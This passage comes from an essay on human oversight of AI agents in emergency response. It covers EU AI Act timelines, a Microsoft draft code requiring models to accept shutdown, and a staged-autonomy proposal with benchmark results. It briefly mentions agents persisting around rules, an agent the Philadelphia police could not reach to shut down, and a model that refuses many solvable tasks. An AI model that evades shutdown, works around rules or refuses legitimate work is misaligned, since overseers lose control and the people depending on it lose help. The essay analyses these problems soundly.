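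Nobody has to comply with the duty yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments have moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI built into products or serving as a safety component. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* says the proposal for these amendments changed the timing of the duties but not their content.

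Annex III's high-risk uses include AI that dispatches emergency services or sets priorities for dispatching them. An agent that assigns search areas to robots might qualify, but this is uncertain because the robots are already at the scene. An agent that browses random web pages probably would not count as high-risk. Article 14 is written for the people assigned to oversee a system, so it would not have given the Philadelphia police a way to reach anyone.

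Microsoft has drafted a 37-page code of conduct for its own models, meant to keep people in meaningful control and to guide the development of models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

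The rule about failing a task addresses the persistence that Anthropic described more directly than the rule about shutdown does. Accepting shutdown helps only when someone knows there is something to shut down, and the police in Philadelphia did not know. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so there is no evidence on how well its models would follow either rule. In the earthquake example, an agent that accepted shutdown would still need to leave each robot with a safe instruction.

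### Should an agent have to earn its autonomy?

*Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent used in a crisis should gain autonomy one step at a time. At each step it must show that it is reliable, that it declines questions that cannot be answered from the data, and that others can check its evidence. The proposal concerns agents that analyse satellite images, for example to map floods, but an agent that sends out search robots might well depend on such a map.

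They describe five levels of autonomy. At the first level, an agent finds images. At the second, it drafts maps for an analyst to edit, and at the third, it runs longer tasks with checkpoints. At the fourth, it produces a finished map for a person to approve, and at the fifth, it acts without approval. They conclude that current evidence supports only the first two levels.

That evidence comes from 12 published sets of tests. Only one repeated its runs, three included questions with no answer, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. In one set that covered only disasters, the best of five agents scored 7 percentage points below an expert's sequence of steps on tasks that needed two or three uses of a software tool, and 56 points below on tasks that needed 11 or more.

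Accuracy also poorly predicted whether a model would decline an unsolvable task. In another set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the solvable tasks but rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones. OpenAI's o4-mini rejected 90% of the unsolvable tasks, but also about 23% of the solvable ones. A rescue service using o4-mini would have received fewer baseless maps but missed out on many good ones.

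These models are all older than the best ones now available, so their scores probably underestimate what current agents can do. The gaps in testing are a more lasting problem, because a higher score would still not show whether a newer model gives the same answer twice.

Angelidis and colleagues propose measuring this by estimating the chance that several runs of the same task are all correct. If an agent does a task five times and gets it right four times, its accuracy is 80%. But only four of the ten groups of three runs contain no error, so the estimated chance that three runs are all correct is 40%. The 40% figure is more informative for an agency that will use the agent throughout a long night.

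An agent would then work through past emergencies using only the images available at the time. Next, it would run during live events without anyone using its results. After that, its maps would go through the service's normal quality checks. Finally, it could handle low-risk tasks alone, but would lose that permission if its performance changed. The service using the agent would set the pass marks.

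Testing an agent by replaying past emergencies puts nobody at risk, but it scores the agent against the maps delivered by analysts, who also make mistakes. An agent that correctly labelled the houses people had misjudged after Hurricane Laura would have lost marks.

The harder objection is that people can also die because of delay. Angelidis and colleagues write that "a declined request costs minutes, a confident wrong map can cost lives", but someone who is bleeding or short of air can die in a few minutes. Their procedure could also keep a useful agent out of service for years, since a city may have very few earthquakes or major floods in which to test it.

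How much this matters depends on what happens without the agent. Suppose the agent plans a search 18 minutes faster than a person, and a bad plan wastes an hour. Counting only time, an agency should use the agent's plans unless they go wrong over 30 percentage points more often than a person's. An agency that demanded near perfection could lose lives while waiting for a person's plan.

However, the calculation assumes that someone notices a bad plan within the hour, and the silent failures at Hurricane Ian make that doubtful. It also leaves out the option of having a person approve the plan. If approval takes two minutes, the agency still saves 16 of the 18 minutes and has a chance to catch the worst errors. Angelidis and colleagues warn that people rubber-stamp plans when they cannot see the agent's uncertainty or evidence, so approval is worth the two minutes only if the display shows both.

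The objection is most convincing where a mistake is easy to undo and nobody is free to make the decision. An agency could therefore let the agent do some tasks on its own before it has passed every test. In the earthquake example, the agent could move a drone between empty streets without asking, but would need the supervisor's approval to send a ground robot up a staircase that firefighters are using. If the supervisor didn't answer, the robot would wait at the bottom.
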